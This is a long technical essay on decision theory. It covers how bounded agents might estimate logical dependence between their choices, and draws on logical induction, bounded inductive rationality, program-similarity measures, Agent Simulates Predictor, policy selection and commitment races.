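The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrational" for cooperation between players who each expect the other to reason as they do. For Alice to cooperate on this basis, she must be confident enough that Bob will choose as she does, and her decision theory must treat that as a reason to cooperate, which CDT does not.

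For the first requirement to hold, Alice and Bob need to follow EDT, form their beliefs in ways that lead to similar conclusions, and have seen similar evidence. If both follow EDT but only Alice believes that their choices are correlated, she cooperates and Bob defects.

Suppose Alice and Bob are each convinced that the other's choice depends on their own. One could argue that their conviction doesn't create any dependence. In the extreme case, Bob is a machine that always cooperates. Alice believes that his choice depends on hers, so she cooperates and gets 3, when she could have defected and got 5. Two sincere believers could be making the same mistake about each other. Both cooperate and get 3, and nothing they observe corrects them. But if Alice began to have doubts and defected, Bob would keep cooperating unless the same doubts had occurred to him.

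The natural reply is that Alice must act on her beliefs, however she formed them. Suppose that she and Bob reached exactly the same beliefs by different methods and from different evidence. They use the same decision procedure, and each correctly believes that the other shares both the beliefs and the procedure. They should then cooperate, even though they formed their beliefs differently.

This reply is correct for the case it describes. Alice and Bob run the same procedure on the same inputs, so their choices are connected even by the causal variant's standard. The labels on FDT's decision node include an agent's beliefs but not how she acquired them. The machine that always cooperates isn't a counterexample, because Alice's belief about it is false. In practice, though, how two agents acquire their beliefs affects how likely those beliefs are to match. People with different evidence and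 different ways of weighing it will rarely end up with identical beliefs, and each has to judge from the outside whether the other's beliefs match their own.

Screening off also limits what they can usefully know about each other. Suppose Alice learns that Bob is convinced their choices are connected and so is certain to cooperate. Then p and q are both 1, and she does better by defecting. It helps her to know that Bob starts from the same beliefs and reasons in the same way, as long as she doesn't yet know what he will conclude.

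## How could a limited agent estimate how far another's choice depends on its own?

Joan can apply the conditions for cooperation only if she has values for p and q, the probabilities that Peter cooperates if she does and if she doesn't. The examples so far supplied these values, but a real agent has to estimate them. To do that, Joan needs to estimate how the output of one unfinished computation varies with the output of another. If she ran Peter's procedure to the end, she would know his choice, and her own would give her no further evidence about it. Running her own procedure to the end wouldn't help either, because she would then have already decided.

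Ordinary probability theory does not allow such estimates, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it. So a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it. The same applies to the claim that Peter's procedure outputs "cooperate".

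### A market in unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues replace perfect consistency with a weaker standard, which they describe in terms of a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy and sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means she gives the sentence a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of n characters or fewer.

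A trader is a strategy for placing orders based on the prices up to the current day. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². On any day, the trader's holdings have a range of possible values, given the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over all days, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

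Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 50 cents forever.

Orders must also vary continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence such as "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" by buying whenever the price was below 50 cents and selling whenever it wasn't. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is some price at which it does neither.

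Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any process that publishes theorems in this way, some algorithm computes prices that meet the criterion.

### What the market learns about two computations

Suppose Joan and Peter play a new game every day, and their procedures are so slow that nobody will know the outputs for years. Suppose also that for each game there is a proof that they make the same choice, as with the twins in the red room and the blue room. If an efficient program can list the sentences "Joan cooperates in game n if and only if Peter does", the inductor learns to give the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the proofs are far too long to have been found by then.

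If there is no such proof, the inductor can use frequencies instead. When the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign about 10% probability to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. Suppose the games similarly look random to every reasoner with about as much computing time as the inductor. If Joan cooperates in 50% of them and both agents cooperate in 41%, the prices approach those figures. Joan can then calculate p as 0.41/0.5, or 0.82, the value in the earlier example with agents who were 90% accurate.

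These are conditional probabilities, so they suit the evidential variant. They don't help the causal variant, because a record of past games can't show whether Joan's node has an arrow to Peter's act.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run. A trader can earn only a finite amount from prices on a finite number of days, so the criterion allows any prices for the first billion days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Logical induction shows that good estimates of p and q are possible in principle, but if Joan meets Peter only once, it doesn't show that her estimates are good.

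### Actions the agent never takes

Joan may learn little about q, the probability that Peter cooperates if she defects, even from an accurate price for "Joan and Peter make the same choice." Suppose the price is 99 cents, which implies a 99% probability. The probability that she defects and Peter cooperates is then at most 1%. If Joan is 50% likely to defect, q is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. But if she is only 1% likely to defect, Peter might cooperate in all of those cases or none of them, so q could be anything from 0 to 1. The surer she is that she will cooperate, the less she can learn from the price about what would happen if she defected. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, calculating q means dividing zero by zero when she is certain that she will cooperate.

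This can lead an agent to make a bad choice permanently. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an agent who repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, using a logical inductor to estimate what each choice would yield. One would expect her to learn to take the $10. But Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors she ends up taking the $5 every time. Imagine that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent gets $5 if she takes the $5, which is correct, and that she gets nothing if she takes the $10. The second bet is void unless she takes the $10, and because of the bet she never does. The trader never loses money, so no other trader can correct the price. (The agent in *Troll Bridge* has a similar problem.)

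One remedy is to make the agent explore by sometimes taking actions she would otherwise almost never take. This works in this example because she tries the $10 now and then and learns what it is worth. But it fails when another agent is predicting her. Suppose that Peter has about as much computing power as Joan and tries to do whatever she does. He can't tell when she is about to explore, so when she defects at random, he still cooperates. With the textbook payoffs, she gets 5 instead of 3 and learns to defect. Peter learns to expect this and defects too. Joan correctly measured how often Peter cooperates when she defects at random, but she needed to know how often he would cooperate if she defected deliberately.

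Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the loss is easy to calculate. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but also gets 100 times the probability that her own logical inductor assigned to her taking the 5. She gets about 105 each time if she almost always takes the 5, and about 10 if she almost always takes the 10. But when she explores, the inductor's probability is the same whichever she takes, so the 10 always looks better by 5. She therefore learns to take the 10, and gets less than a tenth of what she could have had.

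His second obstacle affects the proposal that Joan should decide from the beliefs she had before she worked out the ideal recommendation. Suppose an agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor doesn't. She takes 5 or 10 as before. If the bit is 1, she also gets 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to her taking the 5 when the bit is 0. Taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 would earn her an average of 57.5. But once she knows the bit, the 10 is always better, so she always takes it and gets 10. An updateless agent would avoid this by choosing a policy from her prior. According to Garrabrant, nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor because, unlike a Bayesian's, its early beliefs aren't a prior that one can return to.

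### Learning from a record of promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid conditional expectations altogether. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, she chooses an option, estimates the reward she will get, and then gets it. The theory doesn't say what she would have got from the other options. A hypothesis is any rule that, like the agent, recommends an option and promises a reward. Given a set of hypotheses, she counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions:

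1. In the long run, her estimates are no higher on average than her actual rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must test it by following its advice. She may go on rejecting it only if it does badly enough in the tests that its total shortfall (what it promised minus what she got) grows without limit.

Suppose she keeps taking $5 when she could take $10, and correctly estimates that she will get $5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" predicts a higher reward every time, so she has to test it. She gets $10 in every test, so the hypothesis's shortfall stays at zero and she can reject it only finitely often. After that, she must estimate at least $10, and she can avoid overestimating only by taking the $10, regardless of any bets about what would have happened.

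Their main theorem is that an algorithm can meet both conditions in only slightly more time than the hypotheses need. The algorithm holds an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of money, but each gets a small allowance so it can eventually bid again. The extra time is unavoidable because, without it, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward. That hypothesis would outbid her estimates forever, and she would never test it.

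Suppose that two such agents, Joan and Peter, play each other, and that they are exact copies who always see the same things. Whenever Joan cooperates, so does Peter, and she gets 3. The hypothesis "cooperate and get 3" is therefore always correct, so her average reward must rise to at least 3. She gets only 1 when both defect, so she must learn to cooperate almost always. (The theory measures rewards from 0 to 1, but the scale makes no difference.) The same reasoning leads these agents to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

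If they aren't copies, much less follows. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of these agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than she could guarantee herself. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Here are some of the patterns that the theorem allows:

| Pattern of play | Joan's average | Peter's average |
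|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect in 99% of games and cooperate in 1% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Joan always cooperates, Peter defects in 60% of games | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, which some other theories of learning don't allow, but not that it is likely. The theorem also doesn't require the agents to be similar.

In the proof, the agents cooperate in most games and sustain that cooperation by setting aside a few in which one of them tests her options while the other plays whatever is worst for her. Joan therefore tests defection only when Peter is defecting. Each test of the hypothesis "defect and get 5" yields 1, so she has good reason to reject it. In Garrabrant's example, Joan tested defection while Peter was cooperating, so it looked profitable. An agent's estimates of p and q thus depend on how the other agent behaves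 during her tests. Even two very similar agents will learn to defect if they test at different times and neither can foresee the other's tests.

The method also needs a long series of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim that their agents make good choices from the start, and an agent who meets a stranger once has no earlier tests against him to draw on.

### Comparing the programs themselves

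If Joan has no record to learn from, she might try to measure how similar Peter's program is to hers. TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, suggests asking how much a good but limited predictor would change its forecast of what one computation will output after learning the other's output.

This can reveal connections that don't show up in ordinary statistics. Let X and Y be two hard, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 if exactly one of them outputs 1. If X and Y are both as unpredictable as fair coins, learning Y doesn't change the odds that Z is 1. But a predictor with limited time has to work on both X and Y if it knows neither. Once it knows Y, it can spend all its time on X, and the accuracy of its forecast of Z might improve from 50% to 80%.

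However, the measure depends on the predictor's ignorance. If the predictor can compute Z itself, no other output changes its forecast, so nothing appears connected to Z. TsviBT concludes that the idea doesn't work as stated. The measure also gives Joan's choice less influence as she gets better at predicting Peter, which is the screening-off problem again.

The post *Logical Correlation* instead compares what the programs do at each step. It treats each program as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that writes 0s and 1s on a tape, and gives each pair of programs this score:

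> score = d(o₁, o₂) + 1 − exp( − Σ γᵏ × d(t₁[l₁ − k], t₂[l₂ − k]) )

Here o₁ and o₂ are the final tapes, l₁ and l₂ are the numbers of steps, and t₁[j] is the first program's tape after j steps. The sum starts at k = 1, the step before the end, and goes back to the start of the shorter program. The function d measures how different two tapes are, and γ is a number below 1 that gives earlier steps less weight. A lower score means the programs are more similar, and two programs whose tapes match at every step score 0.

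Suppose program A fills four cells with 1s from left to right. Program B fills the same cells but swaps the last two steps, and program C works from right to left. Program D copies A until the last step and then does nothing. Let d be the number of cells that differ, and let γ be ½.

| Tape after | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1 step | 1000 | 1000 | 0001 | 1000 |
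| 2 steps | 1100 | 1100 | 0011 | 1100 |
| 3 steps | 1110 | 1101 | 0111 | 1110 |
| 4 steps | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |
| **Score against A** | 0 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1 |

A and B have the same output and differ only after three steps, in two cells. The sum is ½ × 2 = 1, and the score is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. A and C differ in two cells after three steps, four cells after two steps and two cells after one step. The sum is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 2 = 2.25, and the score is about 0.89. Programs with the same output always score below 1, so 0.89 is close to the worst score such a program can get, even though C is A's mirror image and does exactly the same thing with left and right exchanged.

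*Logical Correlation* acknowledges this failure and proposes a more complicated formula. The formula estimates how much each cell contributes to the output at each step, then rearranges one program's cells to match the other's as closely as possible. This handles mirror images, but it can make quite different programs look alike. It still fails if one program does the left half of a task first and the other starts with the right half.

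A more basic problem with either formula is that Joan could compare the programs' steps only after both had finished, and by then she would know what Peter does. She also couldn't work out p and q from a score of 0.63. And the reverse twin scores as dissimilar because his output is different, even though his choice depends completely on the agent's.

The post considers using mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One would run both programs on many different tapes and see how much the history of one reveals about the history of the other. The post describes this method as mathematically attractive, but notes that it requires very many samples and only works for programs whose inputs one can vary.

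Mutual information between the programs' histories has another drawback if both programs start from the same random tape. Each history includes the tape, which is enough to run the other program and reproduce its whole history. With four random cells, the mutual information is therefore four bits for every pair of deterministic programs, however different they are. Comparing only the outputs doesn't solve this. If the inputs are positive numbers, the output of a doubling program determines its input, and hence the output of a squaring program. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to compute one output from the other, which TsviBT's limited predictor was supposed to capture.

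Computer scientists also have a stricter test, called bisimilarity. Two programs are bisimilar if an observer watching them step by step could never tell them apart. The result depends on what the observer can see. If she sees only how many 1s are on the tape, A, B and C are all bisimilar, while D differs at the last step. If she sees where the 1s are, no two of the four are bisimilar. *Logical Correlation* rejects this test because it gives only a yes or a no, and the aim is a measure that comes in degrees.

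### Is dependence a matter of degree?

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should treat exact copies of herself as fully under her control, and that her control over approximate models and similar agents "should drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases". They ask how this would work but don't answer.

Suppose the degree of dependence drops sharply, halving with every bit of code that differs. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, cooperation is the better choice as long as the degree is above 0.001, so Joan could cooperate with programs that differed from hers by up to nine bits. With the textbook payoffs, and a partner equally likely to match either choice, the limit would be one bit. Bits of code are a poor unit, though, since renaming a variable can change dozens of bits without affecting what the program does, while changing one bit can turn "cooperate" into "defect".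 A better unit would count only relevant differences, but that again requires saying which differences are relevant.

On the opposing view, two fully specified algorithms in fully specified situations are either linked or not. We can imagine an oracle that takes both algorithms and returns the combinations of outputs that are possible in the relevant hypotheticals. Degrees of linkage arise only because we are unsure which algorithm the other agent runs, what situation that agent is in, or what the oracle would return. The earlier probability s, that Peter uses the same approximation as Joan, was a degree of this kind.

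When Joan learns more, what she should do can depend on which view is right. Suppose she starts with a degree of 0.1 and the payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares, so she intends to cooperate. She then reads Peter's code and finds that it differs slightly from hers. If dependence is graded, the degree might now be 0.05, and she should still cooperate. If dependence is all or nothing and the difference removes it, the degree is zero and she should defect.

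The all-or-nothing view explains why small changes in Joan's beliefs lead to small changes in her estimate, without a theory of partial links. But it relies on an oracle that nobody knows how to build. Human beings also differ so much in detail that the oracle might find no links between any of them.

A commenter on *Logical Correlation* combines the views by arguing that programs almost never control each other, but that two programs can both follow the output of a third, which he calls a contract. Each program might follow many contracts, and each contract might influence the program's decision only slightly. Each link to a contract would be all or nothing, but two agents could share more or fewer contracts. This fits the earlier finding that limited agents influence each other through shared steps of reasoning. Joan would still have to work out which contracts she shares with Peter and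 whether they are enough to determine what he does.

### FDT as a search over programs

One can also write FDT without a graph, as a search over programs. The environment is a program that takes a policy as its input, runs it wherever the agent's decision matters, and returns the resulting utility. The agent tries every policy and adopts the best:

> best policy = the policy that maximises Environment(policy)

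In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the environment runs the policy once to get the agent's move and again to get her twin's. Suppose each gets 10 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 20 and a lone cooperator gets −20. "Always cooperate" returns 10 and "always defect" returns −5, so the agent cooperates. She only compares what different programs return, so she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible.

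This 2026 formulation specifies what FDT maximises, but a limited agent can't run it as stated. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, and no general method can determine which will finish. A limited agent could consider a short list of policies, stop any that took too long, and find the best one on the list. But two agents with different lists might choose differently.

Simulating the twin causes another difficulty. If he is really a copy of the agent, he searches for a policy as she does, rather than just running "always cooperate". An environment that ran his whole search would have to run the environment again for each policy he tried, and so on without end. The program avoids this by giving him whichever policy the agent is testing. That is reasonable for an exact twin, whose search must end with the same result as hers, but the program assumes this match instead of calculating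 it.

Someone has to decide how the environment program computes Peter's move. If it runs Joan's policy, she cooperates. If it runs Peter's own program, his move is the same whatever policy she tries, so she defects. This amounts to deciding whether to draw an arrow from Joan's decision to Peter's, which Yudkowsky and Soares also left open.

Joan could write an environment that runs her policy with probability s and Peter's own program otherwise. The search then amounts to the earlier calculation with s. She could run it on an ordinary computer in a fraction of a second, but she would have to supply the value of s herself.

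## What changes when one side can compute more than the other?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem might have far less computing power than Joan. Suppose he copies her decision procedure and runs it without the slowest steps. His model is rough, but it comes from her procedure, so Kollin would count his forecast as a child of that procedure, and her decision can still make a difference to the forecast.

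Let a be the chance that the predictor forecasts correctly, whichever act she chooses. The degree of dependence is then 2a − 1, which falls from 0.98 at 99% accuracy to 0.2 at 60%. As with the twins, it has to be above 0.001 for one-boxing to be worth more, so the predictor needs to be right only a little more than 50.05% of the time, which matches Lewis's figure for prisoners. At 60%, one-boxing is still worth $600,000, against $401,000 for two-boxing.

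A similar threshold applies to Parfit's hitchhiker, another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A driver finds Joan dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he believes her promise to pay him $1,000 there. He can't enforce the promise, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost her $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay once they were safe, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them. An FDT agent would pay. If the driver is equally accurate with honest and dishonest passengers, paying is the better policy as long as his accuracy is above about 50.03%.

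These figures assume that the predictor's errors come after a calculation he shares with Joan. Suppose he runs the first nine-tenths of her steps and guesses her decision. If the last tenth rarely changes the result, the shared steps determine his forecast and nearly always her decision, so the threshold applies. But Joan could plan to take one box until his simulation ends, then use her remaining steps to switch to both. A predictor who understood her well enough to expect this would forecast two boxes without running her procedure.

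### Mechanical blackmail

Refusing blackmail can require a much better predictor. In the case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost him and Joan $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that sends Joan a letter and publishes the information unless she pays $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running, and he starts it only if he predicts that she would pay.

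EDT and CDT agents pay when they receive the letter, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, because agents who would refuse never get the letter.

Now suppose that he sometimes blackmails people who would refuse, and let e be the chance that he does. Refusing then costs 1,000,000e dollars on average. Paying costs $1,000, if he always blackmails people who would pay. So refusing is better when e is below 0.001, or 0.1%:

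| Chance that a refuser is blackmailed | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that the FDT agent refuses when the chance of error is 0.09%. They write that she pays if it is 0.011%, which appears to be a misprint for 0.11%.

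A refuser who gets the letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, but she still refuses and loses $1,000,000. The 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT defends such choices by comparing them to a company's policy of never paying ransomware demands. The company attracts few attacks but suffers badly in the rare case when an attacker wrongly expects it to pay. Defenders of FDT judge the agent's policy by its average result, rather than judging her by the one bad case as critics do.

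The table also implies that a blackmailer can profit from making mistakes. A perfect predictor gets nothing from FDT agents, but one who blackmails 1% of refusers by mistake gets $1,000 from each FDT agent, because they now prefer to pay. So a blackmailer might make himself careless on purpose. Under FDT, Joan should pay if he would have been careless anyway, but refuse if he became careless because he predicted that she would give in to careless blackmailers, since his carelessness then depends on her policy.

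### Is the predictor modelling the agent at all?

A record of correct forecasts doesn't show that the forecasts depend on anyone's decision. Each of these three predictors is right 90% of the time:

| How he forecasts | Box full for one-boxers | Box full for two-boxers | EDT | FDT (causal variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "one box", where 90% of people one-box | 100% | 100% | Two boxes | Two boxes |
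| Checks an inherited blood marker | 90% | 10% | One box | Two boxes |
| Runs a rough model of the person | 90% | 10% | One box | One box |

The first predictor would fill Joan's box whatever she did, so she should take both. The second has a record that looks exactly like the third's. But Joan's marker would be the same if her decision function gave a different output, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard the correlation is merely statistical. The 50.05% threshold therefore applies only to the third predictor. (An EDT agent would also take both boxes if she knew her marker and how the predictor used it, because this would screen off her choice from his forecast.)

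Many human predictors are harder to classify. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin suggests that FDT might two-box against a predictor who is just a very good psychologist, for the same reason that it defects against someone with a different approximation. The psychologist may have watched Joan solve other problems, but those solutions are outputs of her procedure on other inputs, so FDT represents them with different nodes from the one for her decision today.

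If the psychologist forecasts from Joan's habits, his forecast would have been the same had she found a convincing new argument for two-boxing last night. If he understands how she responds to arguments and could have worked out what she would conclude from this one, his forecast would have changed. In the second case he has a model of her reasoning, even though he has never run her procedure.

According to the proposal for pragmatic FDT, an agent will usually take both boxes when the predictor is a shrewd person with a good gut sense of who will one-box, even though the predictor's hunches have a real but limited connection to how the agent decides. That advice seems too quick, since a degree of dependence just above 0.001 is enough to make one-boxing the better choice.

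### Agent Simulates Predictor

A predictor who understands Joan's reasoning without being able to run it creates a worse problem, which Gary Drescher posed and which people now call Agent Simulates Predictor. (Yudkowsky and Soares also credit him with the version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent.) His agent follows FDT's close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT). She has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The predictor knows only which theory she follows and how powerful she is. The problem unfolds like this:

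1. Joan simulates the predictor and learns what he forecast.
2. The forecast is now a known fact, so it has a probability of 0 or 1 whichever act she supposes herself to choose.
3. Two-boxing gets her $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the forecast was. She takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without running Joan's procedure, so he forecasts two boxes and leaves box B empty.
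5. Joan's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and she leaves with $1,000.

If Joan had lacked the computing power to simulate him, she could have relied on his accuracy and taken one box. He could have foreseen that too, and she would have left with $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than she gets with the extra computing power.

This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents never expect new information to make them worse off and never need to bind themselves in advance. Joan would pay $900,000 to have her simulator removed before the predictor studied her. The problem is also hard to dismiss as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it. This one seems to meet that standard, because Drescher's predictor fills box B for anyone he can foresee taking only that box.

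Whether FDT falls into the trap depends on how it treats facts that the agent has computed. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see that box B is full. Simulating the predictor is different from seeing the box, because she learns a mathematical fact about the predictor's program, and FDT's formula doesn't specify how to use such a fact. If her graph has an arrow from her decision node to the forecast, she will suppose that the forecast changes with her decision, despite what she has computed, and take one box. If she drew the graph after running the simulation, she might see no reason to include that arrow, because the predictor's program gives one fixed output.

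The predictor left the box empty because he expected Joan to reason that, once she knew his output, he could no longer respond to her choice, so she should take both boxes. CDT agents have always reasoned this way about Newcomb's problem. This reasoning explains why she takes both boxes after running the simulation, but not why she should be the sort of agent who runs it and then acts on the result.

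To make the problem precise, suppose Joan takes the act with the highest provable payoff, like the agent in *Troll Bridge*. She uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and has plenty of time. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but has time only for short proofs. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

Joan can run the predictor's short search herself. If the search leads him to fill the box, she proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If it leads him to leave the box empty, she proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing, and again takes both. The predictor has a short proof that she takes both boxes in either case, so he leaves the box empty.

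Joan now reasons in ZFC with little computing time, and the predictor reasons in PA with plenty. She can't run his search, but she can prove that his prediction will be right, and therefore that the box is full if and only if she takes one box. She finds no proof that any act yields $1,001,000, but she finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so she one-boxes. The predictor has time to run her search, confirms that she one-boxes, and fills the box.

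Joan follows the same rule both times, but gets a thousand times as much when she trusts the predictor instead of running him. Arguably, she is right to take both boxes in the first version, because PA can't prove that ZFC is reliable, so she has no proof that he forecasts correctly. But she still ends up poorer than a simpler agent who always takes one box.

Extra computing power can help an agent against a predictor who runs her procedure, if his simulation is crude enough for her to detect. In one example from the proposal for pragmatic FDT, an agent can tell whether she is inside the predictor's simulation. She takes one box if she is simulated and both if she is real, and gets $1,001,000. But extra computing power hurts her against a predictor who reasons about her from outside.

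### Deciding before computing the forecast

One repair is for Joan to choose a policy before she simulates anything. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed doing this with a logical inductor, the market in unproved sentences that Garrabrant and colleagues designed. Demski explains that because the early market hasn't yet computed the forecast, its prices can reflect the correlation between the policy and the forecast, so Joan can use them to predict what each policy would lead to.

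Suppose Joan has an hour to think. After a minute, she knows that predictors like this one are right 99% of the time, but she hasn't simulated him. She chooses "take one box, whatever I compute later" over "take both". The predictor can follow her reasoning up to that point, so he fills the box. She may later simulate him and learn that the box is full, but under her policy she still takes one box.

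*Predictable Exploration* describes a similar arrangement as a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". An agent is logically updateless if she chooses her policy without using certain mathematical facts, even ones she could prove. In the paper's scheme, the agent uses a market that has run for a short time to choose how she will respond to the prices of a market that has run much longer. She can therefore still use most of what she works out later. If Joan's policy is to take one box but check her tax return with all her computing power, ignoring the simulation in the first problem doesn't make her any worse at the second.

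The unsolved part is when to choose the policy. If Joan chooses too early, her market's prices may be little better than noise. If she chooses too late, she already knows the forecast. In this illustration, the predictor foresees whichever policy she chooses:

| Policy chosen after | What Joan believes about the forecast | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50% likely to match her choice | Take both | $1,000 |
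| 1 minute | 99% likely to match her choice | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| 1 hour | She has computed it | Take both | $1,000 |

The right moment to choose depends on the problem. If the predictor's reasoning is very short, Joan may work out the forecast before she has learned that he is reliable, and then there is no good moment. If he is too weak to follow even a minute of her thinking, she has to choose while he can still follow it. She also can't find the best moment by thinking through the whole problem first, because by then it would have passed.

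Richard Ngo suggested in a comment on Demski's post that a still earlier stage could choose the moment. For example, Joan could use her beliefs after ten steps to decide how to use her beliefs after a thousand steps, and use those to decide how to use her beliefs after a million. *Predictable Exploration* also considers adding stages, but points out that one must still decide which stage is the earliest that should have any power. Adding stages simplifies the first stage's decision, but that decision still relies on the worst information. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* itself calls the method "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight.

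Going back to an earlier state of knowledge isn't always better, either. Suppose a predictor asks Joan for $100 if the millionth digit of π is odd. If it is even, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid had it been odd. Before she computes the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once she knows the digit is odd, paying only loses her $100, but an updateless agent still pays. If the predictor had instead used whether 7 is odd, Joan would have to go back to a state in which she didn't know that. It is unclear why her beliefs in that state should guide her now, or what else she wouldn't know.

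*Doubts about Updatelessness* calls problems of this kind counterlogical mugging. The doubts arose from considering how a logical inductor that never sees any theorems would handle these problems. It questions whether anyone can achieve full updatelessness, rather than only the partial kind that policy selection provides.

Being updateless about mathematics is harder than being updateless about observations. Before a coin toss, Joan can write down what to do if it lands heads and what to do if it lands tails, and her later self only has to look up the answer. Before an hour of mathematics, she can't list everything she might prove, so she has to choose a program for her later self to run. She must therefore control a stronger reasoner, who will know things she doesn't and may reason in ways she can't check.

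### Commitment races

Two players with unequal computing power can face the same problem without a predictor or boxes. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A human playing against a UDT agent doesn't quite know how UDT works, but he has heard that it predicts very well. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so he writes 9. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 despite being the weaker player, and the agent gets $1. The post compares the human's ignorance to a first-mover advantage. He can't adapt to the agent's choice because he can't predict it, so the agent has to adapt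 to his.

The stronger agent could do better with a policy that it chose before making any prediction, such as always writing 5. Suppose that a share w of its opponents would write 9 no matter what, while the rest would respond to its policy. If it gives in to people who write 9, the responsive opponents write 9 too, and it gets $1 from everybody. If it always writes 5, it gets $5 from each responsive opponent and nothing from the stubborn ones:

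> 5(1 − w) > 1

Standing firm is therefore better unless more than 80% of opponents are stubborn. But it works only if opponents learn or infer the agent's policy before they settle their own. If opponents can also commit early, each side gains by settling its policy before thinking about the other, which leads to a commitment race.

Suppose Joan and Peter can each commit immediately to writing 9, or think first and adapt to what they learn:

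| | Peter thinks first | Peter commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Joan thinks first** | $5 each | Joan $1, Peter $9 |
| **Joan commits** | Joan $9, Peter $1 | $0 each |

If Peter's choice doesn't depend on Joan's, she does better by committing as long as he is less than 80% likely to commit. If he reasons the same way, both may commit and get nothing. The player who thinks faster has no clear advantage, because committing takes hardly any thought.

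Acausal influence would help here. Let s again be the chance that Peter's procedure matches Joan's, and suppose that he otherwise thinks first. Committing is then worth 9(1 − s) dollars to Joan and thinking first is worth 5, so she does better to think first if s is above 4/9. Exact twins would therefore never race to commit, but players with very different computing power are among the least likely to match, so acausal influence protects them least.

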